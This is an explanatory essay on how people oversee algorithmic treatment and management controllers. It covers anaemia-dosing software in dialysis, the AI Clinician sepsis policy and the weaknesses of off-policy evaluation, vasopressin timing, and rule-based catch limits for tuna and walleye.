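Clinicians overrode 31 of the software's 561 recommendations (5.5%). The rate may be low because few doses looked unreasonable to experienced staff, or because staff trusted the software too much, so it can't show how carefully they checked. A better test of oversight would be to insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations, with a safeguard to keep those doses from reaching patients, and count how many the staff catch.

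The pilot was too small and short to measure the software's effect on strokes or deaths. Four participants died, and the software group had 20 serious adverse events against 27 in the comparison group. The investigators attributed none of these events to the software. Haemoglobin control clearly improved, but the manufacturer, Fresenius Medical Care, announced the results under the headline *Recent Study Validates Innovative Anemia Therapy Software Improves Clinical Outcomes* (2024).

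### Hospital admissions in Europe

A second Fresenius system, the Anemia Control Model, is a neural network that has run in more than 100 dialysis centres since 2013, according to *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*. Each month it predicts how haemoglobin would respond to different doses of ESA and iron, scores the predictions and recommends the best dose, which a doctor can accept or reject. *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin* describes how the system's prediction model uses a patient's red-cell behaviour in one quarter to predict haemoglobin in the next. The system is certified as a medical device in the European Union.

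The software has been in use long enough for researchers to study hospital admissions as well as haemoglobin. In *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk*, Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues (2024) used records from Fresenius clinics in ten European countries to match about 1,950 patients treated with the software to the same number from clinics that didn't use it. Over the following year, the software group had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years, about 14% fewer than the comparison group's 86.7.

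The death rate was 7% lower with the software (hazard ratio 0.93), but the difference was not statistically significant. With 385 deaths, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.76 to 1.14, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or a modest harm.

The lower admission rate may also have other causes. After matching, about 75% of the software group and about 20% of the comparison group received haemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that removes larger waste molecules. Garbelli and colleagues couldn't adjust for this difference because the clinics that used the software were mostly the same ones that used haemodiafiltration.

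A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If haemodiafiltration alone caused the difference, it would have to reduce admissions by a fraction x such that

(1 − 0.746x) / (1 − 0.195x) = 74.3 / 86.7,

which gives x of about 25%. Three trials that Garbelli and colleagues cite found no significant reduction in admissions from haemodiafiltration, although some earlier studies did. An effect as large as 25% therefore seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the result.

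Other differences also favoured the software group. Among the matched patients, 34% of the comparison group and 22% of the software group had a catheter or graft for access to the bloodstream. The alternative, a surgically joined artery and vein, has fewer complications that need hospital care. The software group also received a higher dialysis dose, and adjusting for dose reduced the difference in admissions to 12%. But its patients were four years older on average, which would tend to raise its admissions.

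The matching method helps explain why these differences remained. Garbelli and colleagues matched patients on a score that estimated how likely doctors in clinics with the software were to accept its recommendations for each patient. But the clinic determined whether the software was available, and the score did not estimate which kind of clinic a patient would attend. Matching on it therefore could not reliably balance differences between clinics, such as equipment or staffing.

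The software group also included only patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the recommendations. If doctors reject more recommendations for unstable patients, this rule removed some of the sickest patients from that group only. The score corrects for this only as far as the recorded measurements reflect how sick a patient is. Estimating a whole treatment policy from hospital records has the same problem.

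All the study's authors worked for Fresenius, which makes the software and runs the clinics, and most of the pilot's authors worked for the company or its research institute. They disclose these ties and discuss the haemodiafiltration problem openly, but an independent trial that randomly assigned clinics to the software would be much more convincing.

### When higher haemoglobin harmed patients

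Anaemia is associated with more deaths, more heart disease and worse quality of life, so raising haemoglobin to a normal level once seemed reasonable. Three large randomised trials tested this: the Normal Hematocrit trial (1998), CHOIR (2006) and TREAT (2009). KDIGO summarises their results as follows.

| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin targets (g/dl) | Results with the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
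| Normal Hematocrit | 1,233 on haemodialysis with heart disease | 14.0 or 10.0 | More deaths, heart attacks and clots in the dialysis access; fewer transfusions and better physical function |
| CHOIR | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 or 11.3 | More deaths or serious cardiovascular events; no added improvement in quality of life |
| TREAT | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13.0, or placebo with an ESA only below 9.0 | No difference in deaths or cardiovascular events combined; more strokes; fewer transfusions and slightly less fatigue |

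The investigators stopped the Normal Hematocrit trial early, although the difference between its groups hadn't reached the statistical threshold set in advance. In CHOIR, the high-target group's haemoglobin averaged only 12.6 g/dl, which means many patients faced the risks of aiming for 13.5 g/dl without reaching it.

KDIGO now recommends keeping the target below 11.5 g/dl. It rates the overall certainty of the evidence as very low because of possible bias, inconsistent results and imprecise estimates. The pooled results show no difference in deaths between higher and lower targets. An overseer who judged treatment by haemoglobin alone would still have considered the high-target groups a success.

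The trials can't show whether the harm came from high haemoglobin or from the large doses needed to reach it, because the high-target groups had both. Garbelli and colleagues cite an analysis across trials that linked high ESA doses to strokes, clots and deaths regardless of the haemoglobin level patients reached. If high doses are themselves harmful, the pilot's lower drug use could benefit patients more than its steadier haemoglobin.

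### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a proxy, or surrogate, can replace the final outcome in a trial. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The central condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, so once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough.

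Haemoglobin probably fails this condition. Suppose two otherwise similar patients both have a haemoglobin of 13 g/dl, one untreated and the other on a large ESA dose. If the drug also raises blood pressure or promotes clotting, the second patient has a higher risk of stroke than the first.

A failure of this kind can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. In an invented example, each extra 1 g/dl of haemoglobin lowers the yearly risk of stroke or death by 1 percentage point, while each extra 50 micrograms of drug a month raises it by 1 point. Raising haemoglobin by 3 g/dl with 200 micrograms changes the risk by

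−3 + 4 = +1 point.

A patient who responds twice as well needs only 100 micrograms, and the risk changes by −3 + 2 = −1 point. This patient is better off and the other is worse off, even though haemoglobin rises equally in both.

The paradox can also occur when the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome at all. People with less severe illness tend to have higher haemoglobin and to live longer, so haemoglobin and survival can be correlated even if raising haemoglobin does nothing for survival. A treatment can then raise haemoglobin and cause harm in some other way.

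Unlike the three trials, the pilot software aims for 10 to 11 g/dl, and it seems to use less drug, so the known risks should fall if they change at all. The remaining argument for it is that steadier haemoglobin is better for patients, but the evidence is mostly observational. Jörg and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether swings in haemoglobin cause deaths or are mainly a sign of more severe illness.

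HIF-PHIs are newer pills that treat anaemia by increasing the body's own production of erythropoietin. They raise haemoglobin, as ESAs do, but KDIGO still prefers ESAs for most patients because long-term safety data on the pills are lacking.

### Combining several early measurements

If one measurement misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may capture it. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed this idea in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Researchers first fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements, using data that contains both, often from past records. They then apply the model to an experiment that has only the early measurements so far. Each participant's predicted outcome is called the surrogate index, and researchers compare its average between the treated and untreated groups.

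Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California. They were able to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years using only employment in the first year and a half.

The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- Treatment in the experiment is random, or as good as random once the analysis accounts for known characteristics.
- The early measurements together satisfy Prentice's condition, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome that bypasses them.
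- The relation between the measurements and the outcome is the same in the past records as in the experiment.

In the invented example, an index based on haemoglobin alone would predict a 3-point fall in risk, while one that also included the drug dose would correctly predict a 1-point rise. A real index for dialysis might add blood pressure, iron levels and signs of inflammation.

The third assumption is hard to meet with dialysis records. Doctors give the largest doses to patients who respond poorly, often because they are inflamed or otherwise very ill. A high dose is therefore partly a sign of severe illness, so the index could exaggerate the harm of the drug. New dosing software could also change the relation by giving large doses to patients who wouldn't have received them before.

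### Projecting deaths from steadier haemoglobin

Recent cost studies already use haemoglobin to predict final outcomes. *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* (2025) presented a cost analysis of the Anemia Control Model. *Health-economic evaluation of a novel personalized digital avatar-based anemia management software* (Gandjour, Kendzia and colleagues, January 2026) presented one for the software from the pilot, now called Anemia inSights. All but one of the second paper's authors worked for Fresenius or its research institute.

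Their estimate for deaths works like a surrogate index with a single measurement. The pilot reduced the standard deviation of haemoglobin by 0.2 g/dl. Observational studies link each additional 1 g/dl of standard deviation to a 9% higher death rate. The projected hazard ratio is therefore

1.09^(−0.2) = 0.983,

or 1.7% fewer deaths. This is right only if steadier haemoglobin causes the lower death rate and the software affects survival in no other way. Gandjour and colleagues themselves expect the lower drug doses to prevent some clots, which would be another way, though a favourable one.

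The projected effect is too small for any realistic trial to check by tracking deaths. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.983 with 80% power would require about 107,000 deaths. If a fifth of patients die each year, that is more than 500,000 patient-years, and the United States had only about 460,000 haemodialysis patients at the end of 2016.

Hospital admissions are a more practical outcome. Gandjour and colleagues project 13 fewer admissions a year per 100 patients, from a starting rate of 149. Their projection scales the effect by dividing 0.2 g/dl of haemoglobin by 0.35 standard deviations, which is doubtful because the two are in different units. A trial could test the result with about 1,300 patients in each group for one year, or perhaps a few times as many, because some patients go to hospital repeatedly and a fair trial would randomise whole clinics. A large dialysis company could run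 this trial in its own network.

Clinics have a financial reason to adopt the software whether or not it keeps patients out of hospital, which makes the test more urgent. Medicare, the US public insurer, pays clinics a fixed amount per dialysis session that includes the anaemia drugs (ESAs), so clinics keep whatever they save on them. Gandjour and colleagues estimate that a clinic would profit by 218 dollars per patient per year after paying for the software and its monitoring equipment. They suggest agreements in which the manufacturer lowers its price or pays rebates if results such as admissions and deaths fall short of agreed levels. The projected effect on deaths is too small to measure in such an agreement, but an agreement based on admissions could work if comparable clinics without the software provided the baseline.

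## A sepsis treatment policy learned from hospital records

The dialysis software works from a model of how the body makes red cells. Where researchers understand the physiology less well, they can search records of past treatment for a policy that seems to keep more patients alive. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used this method in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* to train the AI Clinician to treat sepsis. They also tested the policy on past records rather than in a clinical trial.

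In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages the patient's organs. Intensive-care doctors give fluids through a vein and often add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor almost at once, but it may take weeks to learn whether the patient survives.

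### From hospital charts to a dosing policy

Komorowski and colleagues trained the policy on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and used the other 20% to choose among 500 versions of it. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units across the United States.

The researchers cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar steps, and a patient's group at each step is used as the patient's state. At each step the policy picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, so there are 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is zero, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the doses doctors gave.

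The software counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. It left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would keep to treatments doctors had used. It then used the counts to calculate the expected reward of each action, switched every state to its best action, and repeated these two steps until nothing changed.

The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a slight discount for delay (γ = 0.99 per step). A patient's treatment can involve 18 dosing decisions over three days, and the policy gets a single reward for all of them three months later. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain why they didn't reward good blood pressure instead. Trials have shown that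 improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, so these are unreliable surrogates, as haemoglobin was. For the 128 test units, they used survival to hospital discharge instead, because those records went no further.

The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in the test units were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and under the policy the figure would have been 30%.

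### Estimating survival without a trial

The records show what happened under the doctors' doses, not under the AI Clinician's. Off-policy evaluation tries to close this gap by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The usual method, importance sampling, has four steps:

1. For every state, count how often doctors chose each action. This gives an estimate of their policy, π_b.
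2. Go through one patient's record. At each step, divide the probability that the new policy, π_e, would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would.
3. Multiply the ratios together to get the patient's weight.
4. Take the weighted average of all the patients' rewards.

If s_t is the patient's state and a_t the action at step t, the weight after T steps is

w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

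The AI Clinician's median score on the test units was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give a rough way to turn such scores into death rates in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*:

score ≈ γ^T × (100 − 200m),

where m is the share of patients who die. With 14 steps per patient, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' score implies that 17% die, close to the 16.4% who really died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score implies about 1%. If the records behind its score were only six steps long, the figure would be about 5%, which is also the death rate that *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) quotes as the system's potential. Either would be an extraordinary result in a disease where, by the 2018 paper's own account, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce deaths.

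### Fourteen patients out of 13,943

Suppose treatment lasts ten steps, and at each step doctors choose the recommended action half the time. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy throughout is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Each matching patient gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses a Boston sepsis cohort of this length, with 13,943 patients and ten steps each. About 14 of them would match. If a fifth of patients die under the policy, an estimate from 14 patients has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 10% or 30%. If doctors agreed with the policy only a quarter of the time, the chance of a match would be less than one in a million, so there would probably be no matching patients.

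The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 if one patient's weight dominates. In the example, it drops from 13,943 to about 14.

Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every weight above zero but hardly raises the effective sample size. If the doctors in the example always chose the same alternative when they disagreed with the policy, a single mismatch would cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The roughly 140 patients with exactly one mismatch would together count for less than a tenth of one patient whose treatment matched at every step.

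Evaluations of real policies also rest on very few patients. In a Boston test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 had received treatment that matched a learned policy at every step. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer chances to differ. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. This analysis concerned a policy very similar to the AI Clinician and appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper. The two papers share three authors.

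The problem persists in current research. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 for a policy fitted to doctors' own choices, and cites an earlier study in which the figure was 3.33 out of 2,531.

### Why doing nothing can look best

In the 2018 paper's own comparison, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the method. Gottesman and colleagues had already seen the same effect. They explained that a policy of never treating matches only the records of patients whom doctors never treated, most of whom were not very ill.

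In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That answers the charge that the policy scored well by recommending no treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were as ill as the rest, since importance sampling adjusts only for differences that the 750 states capture.

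A made-up example shows how much an unrecorded difference can matter. Of 200 patients with the same recorded state, half are severely ill in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but the records don't show. Doctors give most of these 100 patients a high dose.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
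| All patients in the state | 33 of 100 died (33%) | 18 of 100 died (18%) |

The high dose saves lives in both groups, but a learner given only the bottom row will recommend the low dose. Importance sampling would then predict a fall in the death rate from 25.5% under the doctors to 18%, but giving everyone the low dose would actually raise it to 30%. Adding more patients with the same pattern would not correct the estimate.

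This is hidden confounding, and a simulator can show it because every outcome is available there. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag trained a policy on simulated sepsis patients while hiding their glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. The off-policy estimates were optimistic, but the policy performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

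Learned policies can also favor doses that doctors rarely tried. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that these policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all of these patients aggressively and many still die, so the algorithm rates an untried option above one with a bad record. The AI Clinician excluded transitions with fewer than five examples, which gives some protection. The 2019 reply adds that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But a dose that doctors choose 5% of the time may go mainly to unusual patients. At that rate, ten such choices in a row would appear in about one record in ten trillion, so most of what the policy would do over a whole stay remains untested.

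The 2018 paper offered a second kind of evidence, which needs no weights. Patients died least often when their doses were close to the ones the policy recommended, and deaths became more frequent as the difference grew. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats, and got similar curves. The sickest patients receive the largest doses, which are far from what almost any policy recommends, so the pattern is weak evidence of whether a policy is good.

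### Coarse states and four-hour steps

Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the recommendations depend on how the software groups patients. They sorted the data into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated this four times, each with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of recommendations. With 200 states the agreement was 14%, compared with the 4% expected from picking among 25 actions at random. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports similar sensitivity to the choice of inputs, time step, reward and random seed in another learning method. An overseer can run this check in an afternoon, without waiting for patient outcomes.

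In a related check, Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different clusterings. The lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of the clusterings, so its advantage was not clear in about a third of them.

Jeter and colleagues also object to the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, so the software could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. The 2019 reply concedes that four hours is coarse and calls it a compromise with the available data.

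When Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician with one-hour steps, it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this was a very different model, built from a small fraction of the original data, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They add that the patient's real doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself, but it suggests a useful form of process oversight. Before anyone uses the system, intensive-care doctors could review every recommendation that leaves very low blood pressure untreated.

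### Testing beside the doctors

Both sides agreed the system was not ready for patients. The 2019 reply describes it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the project, had announced that the next step was a trial in UK hospitals.

According to the trial registry MedPath, the software was to run first in "shadow mode" in two National Health Service trusts, using live data to make recommendations that the doctors on duty would not see. In a second study, doctors would see the suggested dose and say whether it seemed right, too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. The registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants and an end date of June 2023, but gives the study's status as unknown.

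Shadow mode is good at finding practical faults, such as missing data, laboratory results that arrive too late, or a dose that no doctor would accept. It can't show whether an unusual recommendation would have saved the patient, because the patient didn't receive the recommended treatment. Doctors' opinions can't settle this either, because the policy is meant to outperform doctors, and either side could be wrong when they disagree. Letting doctors veto recommendations helps protect patients from gross errors, but a high rate of agreement isn't evidence that the policy improves survival.

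### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA*. For patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, the policy had to decide each hour whether to add a second, vasopressin. A single yes-or-no decision is much easier to evaluate from records than a choice among 25 dose combinations. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

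The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The rule scored better than the doctors' decisions when evaluated by importance sampling. In hours when treatment agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

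Doctors' decisions still rarely matched the rule exactly. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients, and doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them, about 4%.

A policy could also earn reward by starting vasopressin early even if this saved nobody. The reward combined hospital deaths with four early measurements: blood pressure, blood lactate, the norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure called SOFA. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SOFA also counts the vasopressor dose. Large trials have confirmed that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine but have not shown that it reduces deaths overall, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. The rule still scored better under importance sampling when judged on hospital deaths alone. But when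 Kalimouttou and colleagues gave all five parts of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour steps, the rule's link with fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. This measure, the E-value, was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor associated with a 46% difference in both agreement with the rule and the risk of death would be enough. By the same formula, differences of about 27% would make the result statistically insignificant. The records lacked the source of the infection and how long doctors took to control it, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

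Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit than the learned rule seems to offer, so *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on reading AI studies, advises caution. It cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin-type drugs. The comparison is not quite fair, since those trials mostly tested whether to give vasopressin, not when. In the largest trial, which had 778 patients, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group died within 28 days, which *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports as no detectable difference. The less severely ill patients in that trial did seem to benefit, which fits the idea of starting early.

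A trial called VASSPR should help show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch at random between a low threshold for starting the drug (0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or the equivalent) and a high one (0.4). The main outcome is death within 28 days. Both thresholds are fixed rules that people wrote, so the trial can't show whether a learned rule times vasopressin better than a simple cut-off.

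### What a randomised trial would have to measure

No randomised trial of a learned dosing policy for sepsis appears to have reported results by December 2026. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) reviews reinforcement learning across medicine and finds many policies but little evidence from using them on patients. Researchers still score new sepsis policies on the same Boston records, as in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

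The closest evidence is a randomised trial of an AI tool that tells doctors whether they are following a standard set of sepsis measures. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. The trial had 301 patients, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect on survival.

A trial of a dosing policy would need deaths at 90 days as its main outcome, because that is what the AI Clinician learned to reduce. Its size depends on how much benefit is realistic. To detect a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, each group needs about

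n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If the AI Clinician really cut deaths from 17% to 5%, about 100 patients per group would be enough, and a few large hospitals could finish the trial within months. A more believable fall, from 20% to 18%, takes about 6,000 per group.

The trial would also have to record every recommended dose, the dose the patient got, and the doctor's reason for any difference. If doctors rejected half of the changes the software proposed, a benefit of two percentage points might shrink to one, and the trial would need four times as many patients. Without these records, nobody could tell a useless policy from a good one that doctors ignored. Staff who see the recommendations may also treat the comparison patients differently, which is a reason to randomise whole units, as VASSPR does with hospitals.

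Safety monitoring can't wait for the main outcome. A trial that enrolled 12,000 patients over three years would, at any time, have about 1,000 who had been treated but had not yet reached day 90. The monitors would need to track earlier signs of harm, such as deaths in intensive care, dangerous heart rhythms, kidney failure and hours of untreated low blood pressure, with separate figures for the sickest patients.

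The software group could also provide better records for the next policy. Where doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, the software could choose between them at random and log the probability. Researchers evaluating a later policy would know the denominator of the importance weight exactly, and no hidden sign of severity could have influenced the choice. If the trial randomised only one decision per patient, with even odds, about half the records would match any given policy on that decision, instead of one in 1,024.

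## Catch limits and hunting rules revised once a year

A fisheries agency usually has a single stock (the population that a fishery draws on), with one catch limit and perhaps one new survey a year. It therefore can't compare groups with and without a policy, as a sepsis trial can compare hospitals. Fisheries and wildlife agencies have nevertheless relied on controllers for decades. These controllers are formulas or decision tables written by people, not learned algorithms, and anyone can read them before the season opens. An international commission has used one to guide its tuna catch limits since 2011, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used a formal procedure to choose duck-hunting rules since 1995, so both offer long records of decisions made with yearly feedback.

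### Choosing a catch rule on simulated stocks

Management strategy evaluation tests a catch rule before anyone fishes under it. Scientists build a simulator of the fish and the fishery, called an operating model, and run many versions that differ in whatever the scientists are unsure about, such as how fast the stock grows. In each simulated year, the candidate rule sets a catch limit from a survey that contains errors, the fleet takes its catch, and the stock grows or shrinks. After several simulated decades, the scientists compare the catches and the remaining fish under each rule and look for one that does acceptably in all the versions. The agency then follows that rule. This resembles domain randomisation for crop controllers, except that people write the candidate rules.

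A made-up stock shows why the versions matter. Without fishing, it would settle at one million tonnes. When it is small it grows by a rate r of 10%, 20% or 30% a year, and nobody knows which. Growth slows as the stock fills its habitat, so at a size of N million tonnes it is r × (1 − N). If the fleet takes a share h of the fish each year, the stock settles where growth equals the catch:

N = 1 − h/r, with a yearly catch of h × (1 − h/r) million tonnes.

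The table gives the yearly catch in thousands of tonnes, with the remaining stock as a percentage of the unfished one in brackets.

| Share caught each year | Slow growth (10%) | Medium growth (20%) | Fast growth (30%) | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) | 35 (87%) | 30 |
| 7% | 21 (30%) | 46 (65%) | 54 (77%) | 40 |
| 12% | 0 (0%) | 48 (40%) | 72 (60%) | 40 |

Taking 7% gives the same average catch as taking 12%, but the 12% rule wipes out the slow-growing stock. An agency that wants at least 30% of the unfished stock to remain in every version would choose 7%. If growth turns out to be medium, the catch would be about 9% below the 50,000 tonnes that the best share, 10%, would have given.

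### A formula for southern bluefin tuna

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total allowable catch because the stock assessments were so uncertain, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010). In 2002 it began to develop a rule for setting the limit instead. Its members could then agree on how the limit would respond to new data without first agreeing on how many fish there were.

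CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* describes how scientists tested candidate rules against a range of uncertainties and recommended one in July 2011. The Cape Town Procedure has since replaced that rule. It uses three sets of monitoring data to calculate how much the catch limit should change. According to the CCSBT's specifications, the new rule stays exactly as scientists tested it in 2019. The scientific committee passes the result to the commission, which still makes the formal decision.

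Scientists use a stock assessment, separate from the rule, to estimate the size of the spawning stock and judge whether it has reached its rebuilding target. This gives overseers a second check, which could reveal that the tuna were failing to recover even if the rule's inputs looked normal, although the assessment and the rule probably share some data and assumptions. By contrast, the safeguard on the almond-irrigation controller relied on the same soil model used to train the controller.

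Catches of southern bluefin peaked at 81,000 tonnes in 1961 and fell to a record low of 9,459 tonnes in 2011. They have since risen to about 17,300 tonnes, which World Tuna Day's *CCSBT convention area* (2026) attributes largely to strict limits under the two procedures. The increase is encouraging, because the formula allows larger catches only when its monitoring data support them. But the formula also sets the catch, so catches are an awkward measure of its success. We also can't compare this stock with a similar one managed under negotiated limits.

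### Exceptional circumstances

Simulations test a rule only under the conditions that scientists thought to simulate. The tuna commissions therefore allow exceptions. CSIRO (2020), Australia's national science agency, defines exceptional circumstances as events or observations that fall outside the tested range and suggest that the rule's catch limit may be highly risky or highly inappropriate.

Sometimes that range is a pair of numbers. If 95% of the simulations predict a survey index between 60 and 140 for a given year, a reading of 45 would suggest that the real stock is behaving differently from the simulated ones. Other surprises are harder to specify in advance, such as the end of a survey or a fleet that starts catching younger fish. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* acknowledges that a complete list is impossible and instead sets out a process in which scientists check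 every year whether exceptional circumstances exist and whether they are severe enough to justify revising the limit.

The process excludes small adjustments to the limit, or "tinkering", because a rule that officials adjust whenever they dislike the result is no longer the rule that scientists tested. In the made-up fishery, raising the catch from 7% to 8% of the stock would leave the slow-growing version at 20% of its unfished size instead of 30%.

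The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a similar procedure for Atlantic bluefin in 2022. Under the terms published by ICCAT (2023), the commission must adopt the limits that the rule produces for the eastern and western Atlantic unless its scientific committee identifies exceptional circumstances that call for other measures. The committee checks for such circumstances every year but can't set the limits itself. The commission therefore can't depart from the rule on its own, whereas clinic staff in the dialysis pilot could reject any recommended dose.

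The biggest breakdown of a southern bluefin rule happened when it lost a data source. The Bali Procedure depended on an aerial survey of young fish that ended in 2017, so the commission had to develop and test a replacement before it could use it. The replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, uses other data on young fish. The 2020 check for exceptional circumstances also involved a data problem. CSIRO reported that one of the issues under review was resolved after scientists used new data from Indonesia to test and tune the new procedure.

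In both cases the remedy was better data and a new rule rather than overriding one year's limit. These cases show that regular checks can find problems with a controller's inputs, but not whether the same checks would stop a harmful catch limit in time.

### Reinforcement learning in a walleye fishery

Management strategy evaluation can choose only among rules that someone has proposed. Carl Boettiger's group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with fisheries scientists to see whether reinforcement learning could find better ones. They simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under special licences in about 30 lakes in Alberta (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*).

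Walleye populations are hard to manage because a few years produce far more young fish than usual. In the simulator, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number. The controller receives a survey estimate of the total weight of fish, with a typical error of 10%, and chooses what share to harvest. One version of the controller also receives the average weight of a fish.

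The researchers trained two neural networks on six million simulated years each, which took less than two hours. They compared the networks with three simple rules. The first took the same share every year. The second was the Canadian government's default precautionary rule, which bans fishing below a lower threshold, raises the harvest share steadily between that threshold and a higher one, and then holds it constant. The third had the same shape, but a search algorithm tuned its two thresholds and maximum share.

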